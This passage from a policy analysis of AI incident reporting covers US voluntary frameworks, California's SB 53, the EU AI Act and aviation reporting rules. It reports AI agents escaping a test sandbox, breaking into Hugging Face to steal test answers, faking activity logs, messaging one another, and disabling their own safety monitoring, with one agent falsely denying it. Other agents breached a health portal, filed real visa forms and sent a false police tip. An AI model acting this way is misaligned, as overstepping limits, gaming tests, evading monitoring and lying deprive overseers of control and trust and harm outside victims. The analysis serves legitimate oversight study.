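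OpenAI described the flaws only in outline and did not publish the vulnerability reports, so the public can't tell how many attacks still worked on the day of release or whether the British testers thought the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI also wanted these flaws found, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a company would invite officials to look at something it would rather they didn't see.

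### Thirty days of access before release

In June 2026 the administration added a second route for models that are good at hacking. Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government then choose those partners together.

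The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, after consulting other officials and using a classified set of cybersecurity tests. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that excelled at designing biological viruses but was mediocre at hacking might not qualify. Because the tests are classified, the public can't check what threshold the NSA set.

A May draft allowed an access period of up to 90 days, but some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The change from the draft seems to have favored business, judging by the headline of Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The limit matters less than it seems, because a developer can offer fewer days or none. The order also rules out using its framework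 as the basis for a mandatory license or for official approval before release.

Conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property require the government to protect what it receives. These protections may persuade a hesitant company to take part, but they also make it unlikely that the public will learn much from the tests.

### The White House demand of October 2026

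On September 29, 2026, after a summer of breakouts, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met Trump at the White House and signed the Accord on Super Intelligence (Fischer and Presta). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that nobody can sue to enforce it.

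Days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to work out how the government should handle the technology (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force first acted after news that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications to the State Department (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

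The demand to report "incidents" "immediately" sets a stricter deadline than any in the state laws and covers more than California's four categories. But it doesn't have the force of those laws. Congress has not required these reports, and the task force did not specify a penalty for withholding one. A company that received the warning might reasonably have been unsure which incidents to report, to whom, and how quickly.

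The task force began to address those questions on October 15, when it adopted its charter. It assigned the reporting process to Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering and one of its vice chairs. The process is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The charter gives the government 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle its approach. Stan, citing a White House account, notes that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

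The government does have ways to pressure a company. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A supplier that hid a serious incident could put that business at risk. Andrew Ferguson, another of the task force's leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The commission might have a case against a company that advertised that it reported every incident to the government and then didn't, though it would find it harder to pursue a company that had made no such promise.

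By mid-November the task force had softened its approach, advising federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the news page of the software company Emergent. Officials reportedly worried that the old standards for regulatory action discouraged companies from sharing information. Michael was still discussing reporting protocols with the companies.

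This resembles a fairly weak safe harbor. Each agency can decide how far to follow the advice, which doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. An engineer's frank account of a failed safeguard could therefore still be used in a California lawsuit.

### A federal definition of a near miss

On October 16, the day after the task force's meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. Its most useful contribution to reporting may be two definitions.

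A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Suppose an agent in a coding test finds a way onto the open internet, looks around and stops. It has hurt and deceived nobody, so California wouldn't require a report. Under the federal practices, this is a control incident if the agent's action was significant. It would be a near miss if an engineer had noticed the gap and closed it just before the agent got through. No state reporting law covers ordinary near misses like this.

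Under the definition, if an agent obeys instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies regard the agent's actions as instructed, so they don't treat those actions as the primary cause of a control incident. The bioweapons finding isn't a control incident either, because the model did what its testers asked. The practices address agents that disobey, so they leave out much of the danger from frontier models, which comes from agents obeying people they shouldn't.

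Under the first practices, which concern prevention, companies should give agents only the access they need, route their network traffic through a monitored gateway and assume that agents will often find and exploit weak points. The agencies warn against relying only on other AI systems to monitor an agent (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Chris Painter, president of the testing organization METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there was too much data for people to read.

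After an incident, companies should preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agent did and find the root cause, then strengthen their controls before the agent resumes work. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the document creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. He argues that a collection of reports could reveal which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. The brief reports that California requires would be much less useful for this.

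A developer that ignores all ten practices breaks no federal law. The NSA could only "strongly encourage" organizations to adopt them. If California judged the practices strict enough to replace its own incident-reporting rules, it could penalize a large developer that chose to follow them instead and then failed to do so.

### What companies tell each other

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information with one another about flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards, attempts to attack or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities. The agreement focuses on threats to public safety and national security, such as help with biological weapons.

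If a company found a phrase that unlocked nerve-agent instructions in its own model, it could use this sharing to warn competitors whose models might have the same weakness, without publishing the phrase. Their engineers could act on the warning within hours, whereas a government office might first need someone to explain it. But the agreement is between companies and gives no government a right to see what they exchange, so several competitors could know about a dangerous flaw without any public official knowing.

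### Attempts to override the state laws

While federal officials were building voluntary arrangements, the White House was trying to remove binding state rules. On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. Under the order, some states could lose federal broadband money. The order also called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) described the aim as sparing companies an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime".

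An executive order can't repeal a state law. A court has to strike the law down, or Congress or an agency acting within its legal powers has to override it. Trump's order didn't stop New York or Illinois from enacting their reporting laws. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork production that had large effects on farmers in other states, which makes it harder to attack a state law merely because it affects business elsewhere. The order's supporters can still argue that 50 sets of rules would burden a national industry, but that ruling weakens their case. There is also no binding federal reporting rule for the state laws to contradict.

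In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. That dispute had little to do with catastrophic risk. As of early December, the department does not appear to have sued over the California, New York or Illinois reporting laws.

Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House tried again with a national legislative framework that asked Congress to override state laws it considered burdensome. The White House's summary of the framework lists children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce among its subjects, but doesn't mention reports of dangerous capabilities or loss of control. If Congress overrode the state laws on those terms, it could remove the only binding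 American reporting duties specific to frontier AI without replacing them.

Some members of Congress want federal law to require reporting instead. A House bill of June 25, 2026 deals with reporting by AI developers, but it had not become law by the end of November, when Fischer and Presta were still describing the gap in federal law. CyberScoop has also reported on a bill to create a federal body that would investigate hacks by AI.

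### Is it better to ask or to compel?

Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up. In about a week in October, the White House demanded disclosure and put an official in charge of the process, and three agencies published a definition that covers near misses. By contrast, the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the duties on frontier models until two years later. An agency can also revise guidance when a new kind of incident occurs, while a legislature may need a year to change one clause. However, getting companies to report under a definition is much harder than publishing one.

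A better argument is that companies don't trust an agency that may fine them, so they volunteer little to it. Hoefer points out that a candid report can record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. OpenAI has reason to take this risk seriously, because California's complaint against it relies partly on what it told the attorney general's investigators.

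Each side also has expertise the other lacks. Developers understand their models, and the government has classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers that it can't give to a private company. Working together lets government experts test a model without making either side's secrets public. Federal disclosure law generally protects commercial information that a company keeps private and gives to the government in confidence.

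But a voluntary system lets the company decide when to tell officials bad news, and companies can be slow to do so even when they have reason to want a reputation for candor. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian government health portal, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologized and admitted that it should have shared its early findings. Google did not tell the public that its model had hacked three companies until a newspaper asked for comment nearly two months later.

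*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper by the research organization GovAI, concludes that existing systems don't reliably get incidents reported or independently investigated. The public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI companies or their victims. GovAI's criticism also applies to the EU and state laws, so making a rule binding isn't enough if its definition is too narrow.

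Voluntary testing also gives a testing institute a reason to go easy on a company's current model, because the institute needs the company's permission to see the next one. The same problem can affect private evaluators. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of little-known organizations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity firms. Those firms would also have paying clients to please, so hiring them wouldn't remove the conflict of interest.

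The administration still prefers cooperation. When the accord was signed, the vice president praised working with companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make outside testing mandatory.

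Cooperation seems to work best when the company wants help, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent, and much less well when a report could bring a lawsuit or delay a valuable product. The developer with the bioweapons-capable model could ask CAISI to check its finding, and government biologists might judge the danger better than its own staff. But if the developer expected them to recommend against using the model, federal law would let it keep the finding to itself.

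## Did the reporting laws cover the AI incidents of 2026?

The reporting laws mostly did not cover the AI incidents of 2026. AI agents got into other organizations' computers several times that year, but at the end of November Fischer and Presta concluded that no breakout so far had clearly met the American states' definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require an injury or enormous damage, and no one seems to have been physically hurt in any of these incidents. OpenAI did report the best-known break-in, at Hugging Face, to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

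### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, it disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, in a campaign of more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

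OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It had also tried to cut them off from the internet, but they got online anyway. The models identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test's answers and broke in to get them. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, gives the dates that matter for a reporting deadline:

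- **Late May:** An internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
- **July 5:** After the agents caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. It closed the routes it knew about and then resumed testing.
- **July 10 to 12:** The agents found Hugging Face login credentials and broke into its servers.
- **July 19:** A security alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity.
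- **July 20:** OpenAI connected that activity to the Hugging Face breach.

The managers who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

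### Was it a critical safety incident?

Only California's SB 53 was in force at the time, but the answer will also matter in New York and Illinois from January. The agents had clearly escaped OpenAI's control, but nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so the incidents don't fit the three categories of reportable incident that require harm.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer. An incident must meet all of the category's elements, which Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

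**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the models may just have used every means they had, and that public reports did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. More evidence came in August from an outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking logs is hard to explain as mere persistence, so the case for deception is stronger than it was in July.

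**Subverting controls or monitoring.** The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. However, the statute covers deception used "to subvert" controls, and OpenAI could argue that the agents escaped through a software flaw, which required no deception. The forged logs would then count only if they helped the agents avoid monitoring.

**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.** KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, arguing that the test was designed to bring out hacking skills in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the statute's wording better. Under the broader reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything an unreleased model did, because such models spend much of their time in tests.

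Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest element to satisfy. A model that can hack on its own could do more harm, but so could most models that are more capable than their predecessors. An incident with no injuries and little financial damage is also far less severe than one with 50 casualties.

There is a reasonable argument on the other side. The statute's list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and these agents did both. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions without human direction. It would be awkward for the company to say this publicly while telling California that the incident demonstrated no material increase in risk. But it could say that the breach only revealed an existing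 risk.

So the deception category might cover the breach, but a company's lawyers could reasonably advise against reporting it. Arnold and Llerena object to the test because officials often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone, or what the event implies about future risk, until they have the information a report is supposed to give them.

### California's answer

California decided that the breach wasn't reportable, though a court would not have to agree. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Cal OES did not explain in either statement which element was missing. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings,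 so he may not have known about the forged logs.

At the same hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, was not sure that anyone was complying with the law at all.

Even if SB 53 had applied, it would have added little to what OpenAI published. Counting from July 20, when OpenAI made the connection, the company would have had until August 4 to send Cal OES a short description. That was two weeks after its first public statement. New York's 72-hour deadline, had it applied, would have fallen on July 23, also after the statement.

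OpenAI's August account went much further than the four items California requires, for instance by describing the missed signs in May. But OpenAI also limited the outside investigation. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Those are among the questions Arnold and Llerena thought officials most needed answered.

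### Did EU law require a report?

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach. Whether it had to depends on whether the AI Act covers a model that is still in testing, and whether the harm was serious enough. OpenAI had good reasons to contact its regulator even if the law didn't require it, because its agents had just made headlines around the world.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. But the same provision excludes real-world testing from the exemption. As MLex (2026) reported, it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. OpenAI could point out that it never chose to test anything on Hugging Face. The Commission could reply that a company that fails to contain its research shouldn't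 benefit from an exemption for contained research.

Another difficulty, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, is that the reporting duty may begin only at release, and the model mainly responsible for the breach was never released. The argument for a duty to report what GPT-5.6 Sol did is therefore stronger, since OpenAI described only the other model as unreleased.

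Fischer and Presta doubt that the breach fits the Act's definition of a serious incident. It didn't kill or injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure, and it is hard to show serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. However, OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day limit for reporting such breaches. Counting from July 20, OpenAI had until July 25.

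The definition might also apply if the agents took personal data, because it includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and data protection is one of those rights. Public accounts don't make clear whether the private data they took included anything personal. If it did, somebody had to report the breach under data-protection law. The law firm HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) explains that British and EU data-protection rules apply in the same way when the attacker is an AI. But the duty to report falls mainly on the organization that held the data, which here was Hugging Face.

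*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If agents built only on an unreleased model escaped and spent a week on the internet without damaging anything, OpenAI could dispute both that the Act applied and that any harm occurred.

OpenAI's handling of two smaller incidents suggests that it interprets the reporting duty narrowly. In September, independent researchers revealed that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*) that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the library for harmless tasks, and that it couldn't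 confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

The other incident involved a German-language website that OpenAI's agents took over in May and used as a message board. Euractiv wrote on September 18 that OpenAI hadn't reported it, but The Next Web says the Commission confirmed that OpenAI has filed a report. The company may have filed late. The Next Web also says that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has shown any measurable harm, so it isn't obvious which of the Code's deadlines would apply.

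The AI Office can demand documents whether or not it wins this argument. According to Constantin, in its first requests to leading developers it asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government didn't hear of it until September, after a month's delay for which OpenAI apologized. Australia's prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to the magazine Information Age.

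SB 53 probably didn't require a report. There were no known injuries, and nothing public suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI in a way that increased catastrophic risk. The EU's definition doesn't fit well either, unless the agent exposed personal data or did serious damage that nobody has described.

A report would also have gone to the wrong place, either Cal OES in California under SB 53 or the AI Office in Brussels under the AI Act. Neither law gives the foreign owner of a hacked computer a general right to hear from the developer. A 72-hour deadline wouldn't have helped Australia, because the deadline starts only after something reportable has happened.

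### The visa applications and the false police tip

Anthropic asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to Hoefer. The State Department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself told the government about the applications and disclosed them publicly in October.

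No AI law appears to have required Anthropic's disclosure. The model hurt nobody, and although it sent bad forms to the State Department, it did not deceive Anthropic. An unwanted visa application also falls far short of a catastrophic risk or what the EU calls a serious incident. Hoefer thinks the episode looks like a control incident under the federal practices of October 16, but those are voluntary and came out after the disclosure.

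In July, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, reportedly about a homicide. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, and the police complained about the delay. If officers had acted on the tip and injured someone, SB 53 might have required Anthropic to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury. The duty to report would therefore have depended on how the police responded, even though the model's behavior would have been the same.

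### The agents that weakened their own monitoring

On October 20 OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026).

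These cases come closer to SB 53's deception category than the Medicare or visa incidents do, although they had no outside victim. The agents interfered with OpenAI's monitoring, apparently during ordinary work rather than in a test designed to make them lie. One agent made no false denial, so OpenAI could argue that it didn't deceive anyone and only misunderstood what it was allowed to change.

The agent that lied is a harder case for the company. OpenAI might say that the lie wasn't a means of weakening the monitoring, because the agent had already weakened it by then. But a false denial can keep engineers from turning the monitoring back on. Whether the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk is less clear, though OpenAI's lack of an explanation makes that difficult to rule out. A cautious company would probably report it to Cal OES. OpenAI may have done so without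 the public knowing, because these reports are confidential.

The EU's definition of a serious incident provides less basis for requiring a report, because interference with monitoring isn't one of its four harms. If the agents ran on a released model, the Code might require OpenAI to update its model report, but only if the episode undermined the company's case that the model was safe.

### The incidents side by side

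The last two columns give the likeliest reading of each law where no official has given one.

| Incident | When the developer knew | Who told whom | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the EU AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July | Warning signs in late May; connection made July 20 | Hugging Face told the public July 16; OpenAI told the public July 21 and notified the AI Office | No, according to Cal OES, though the deception category is arguable | Disputed |
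| Medicare portal breach, June | About a month before it told Australia | OpenAI told the Australian government in September | Probably not | Probably not |
| 20 visa applications, May and August | Date unclear | Anthropic told the US government, and the public in October | No | No |
| False police tip, July | Late September | Anthropic told the Philadelphia police in early October | No | No |
| Weakened monitoring, two cases | Date unclear | OpenAI told the public October 20 | Possibly, for the agent that lied | Probably not |

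### Did the companies hide anything?

The gaps in the law don't prove that developers concealed these incidents. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach a day after making the connection, and told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the visa applications. In Philadelphia, most of the delay came before Anthropic had noticed the tip and could report it.

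The Medicare case reflects worse on OpenAI, because the company knew about the incident and waited to disclose it. Outsiders made the RubyGems and German website incidents public, but that alone doesn't show that OpenAI had understood them and kept quiet. Its monitoring could have missed them, as it missed much of what happened in May and June.

These are also only the incidents that somebody discovered and made public. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures, and KQED warned that the others' silence didn't mean they had none. Meta has since disclosed one. A developer that monitored poorly and chose not to publish could have had more incidents than either OpenAI or Anthropic and still look safer.

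### Would a wider law have prevented the breach?

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that SB 1047's audits and required precautions could have helped prevent such losses of control. Both men campaigned for stricter rules, and their argument depends partly on those precautions, which go beyond a reporting law's requirement that companies describe what went wrong.

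A duty to report near misses could still have helped in the six weeks between the first signs and the break-in. If the agents' unauthorized internet access had been reportable in late May, someone at OpenAI would have had to decide whether to tell the state. The managers who opened the July 5 security incident might then have known about the message board and kept the tests closed for longer.

In July, OpenAI blocked a route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected software, but the agents found another way onto the internet by July 8. Cal OES couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop testing, and it might not have read a brief report in June. An earlier report would have given people more chances to prevent the breach, but there is no way to know whether they would have taken them.

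## What must aircraft makers and airlines report?

American airlines and aircraft makers must report many dangerous events even if nobody gets hurt, often within a day. They report to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs and enforces safety rules. Pilots and mechanics can also report problems, including their own mistakes, with some protection from punishment. In 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, Congress required aircraft makers to tell the FAA about an airliner's dangerous design features before the agency approves it.

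### What airlines must report immediately

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires an aircraft's operator, usually an airline or the owner, to notify the nearest NTSB office immediately after an accident or any of 12 kinds of incident. An accident is an event during a flight, or while people are boarding or leaving, in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or in which the aircraft is substantially damaged even if no one is hurt.

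Only one of the 12 kinds of incident, a crew member too sick or injured to do the job, requires harm to a person. The others include:

- a malfunction of the flight controls
- a fire in flight
- a complete loss of information from more than half of certain cockpit displays
- damage of more than $25,000 to someone else's property
- an airliner landing on a taxiway or the wrong runway
- another aircraft or vehicle straying onto a runway, so that a crew must act at once to avoid a collision

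The last item is a near miss, which the American AI laws mostly leave out. If an airliner brakes hard and stops 100 feet short of a truck on the runway, the airline has to notify the NTSB.

The first notice covers basic facts, such as the aircraft, its position, the number of people aboard and what happened. After an accident, the operator has 10 days to file a written report, with a statement from every crew member well enough to give one. After an incident, it files a written report only if the NTSB asks for one. In both cases it must keep the flight recordings, maintenance records and all internal documents about the event until the NTSB says it no longer has to. It may not disturb the wreckage except to rescue people, protect the public or prevent further damage.

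### What manufacturers must report

When the FAA proposed a separate reporting rule for manufacturers in 1969, it argued that an airline knows what went wrong on its own flight, but the manufacturer is better placed to judge whether the same thing could happen on other aircraft. The FAA describes this argument in its 2024 proposal, *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*.

Manufacturers report under section 21.3 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which applies mainly to companies that hold a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design. These companies must report any failure, malfunction or defect in their product that has caused one of 13 listed occurrences, whether or not anyone was injured. The list includes engine failures, fires that start in faulty equipment, toxic gas in the cabin and flight-control problems that interfere with normal control of the aircraft.

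Manufacturers must also report defects that could cause one of these occurrences but haven't yet. If an engine maker discovers cracks in fan blades it has already shipped, and decides the cracks could make an engine fail, it has to tell the FAA even if every engine is running normally. It doesn't have to report cracked blades its inspectors catch in the factory, because the rule covers only products that have left the company's quality system.

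A company has 24 hours to report a failure, with extra time on weekends and holidays. But that period starts only when the company determines that it has something to report, so a slow internal analysis can delay the report by weeks. The company also doesn't have to report a failure that it blames on bad maintenance or misuse.

A report identifies the product and the system involved and describes the problem. If an investigation shows that a design or manufacturing flaw makes the product unsafe, the company must give the FAA its own findings and repair plans if the FAA asks for them. The FAA can order owners to fix every affected aircraft.

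Airlines send the FAA their own reports of mechanical problems, which gives the agency a partial check on the manufacturers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an airline must submit the reportable problems from each 24-hour period within the next 96 hours.

| Report | From | To | Trigger | Deadline | Injury required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | Operator | NTSB | Accident or listed incident | Immediately | No |
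| Accident report | Operator | NTSB | Accident | 10 days | No, substantial damage is enough |
| Failure or defect report | Manufacturer | FAA | One of 13 occurrences, or a defect in a shipped product that could cause one | 24 hours after the company's determination | No |
| Service difficulty report | Airline | FAA | Listed mechanical problems | 96 hours after the 24-hour period | No |

### Confidential reports from pilots and other workers

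On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Dulles Airport, outside Washington, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

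NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how this crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it because NASA doesn't punish pilots. Anyone can send in a report. An analyst studies it, removes whatever could identify the author, and alerts the FAA or another responsible organization if the hazard seems to need action. NASA also publishes many of the reports in a searchable database.

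ASRS received an average of 11,000 reports a month in 2025, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet. That is about 132,000 a year, though a NASA notice described in Wiles's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* puts the annual figure at 100,000. ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports since 1976, and NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026, more than half came from airline and air taxi pilots and only 260 from mechanics.

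The FAA won't use an ASRS report against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still put the violation on record, but it won't fine the person or suspend their license if they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it. This second protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, didn't involve an accident or a crime, and didn't show that the person is unfit for the job. The person must also have had no violations in the previous five years.

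A pilot who misreads a chart and flies at the wrong altitude can therefore report the mistake without having her license suspended for a month, but this protection doesn't cover a pilot who flies drunk.

Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which employees report safety problems to their own company. A committee with members from the company, the FAA and usually a union reviews each report. The FAA generally doesn't penalize people for violations they report this way, but the programs exclude crimes, drug and alcohol use, and deliberate falsehoods. One program for charter operators, which doesn't cover the large airlines, received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in 2025, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*.

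These programs protect individuals, and the FAA has a separate safe harbor for companies. An airline can usually avoid a fine if it reports an accidental violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation at once and puts a lasting fix in place.

The public sees little of the raw information from the airline programs. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on disclosure of safety information* bars the FAA from publishing certain safety reports and data unless it has removed anything likely to identify the people or companies that submitted them.

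### Lies, omissions and honest mistakes

The protections for people who report don't cover lying. The FAA's *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025), a rule in force since November 2025, bans intentionally false statements in documents that companies and individuals send to the agency or keep to show that they comply. It also bans knowingly leaving out a material fact. The FAA can fine violators or revoke their certificates.

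The FAA had wanted to go further and prohibit incorrect statements even when they were honest mistakes. Airlines, pilots and parts suppliers objected that this would make people afraid to report safety problems voluntarily. The FAA changed the rule, so an honest mistake is no longer a violation, but the agency can still withdraw any approval it gave because of one.

### Investigators who don't assign blame

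The NTSB is independent of the FAA, so it can criticize the FAA as well as airlines and manufacturers. Its investigators can take custody of wreckage and recorders, inspect records, and subpoena witnesses and documents. Evidence can still disappear before they arrive. Many cockpit voice recorders keep only the last two hours of sound, and an airline may not realize until the next day that a flight was nearly a disaster. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists a February 2026 rule on 25-hour recorders for newly built aircraft.

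The NTSB investigates an accident to find its probable cause and ways to prevent another. It doesn't decide who is legally at fault, and federal law bars people from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This gives engineers and pilots less reason to withhold information from investigators, although prosecutors and plaintiffs can still gather their own evidence.

The NTSB also depends on the companies it investigates. It usually invites the manufacturer and the airline to contribute technical experts, because few people outside the manufacturer understand a particular engine or flight computer. Companies can't send lawyers or insurers, but the experts they send still have an interest in protecting their employer. The board can only recommend changes, and the FAA has to answer its recommendations but may reject them.

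### What Boeing didn't tell the FAA

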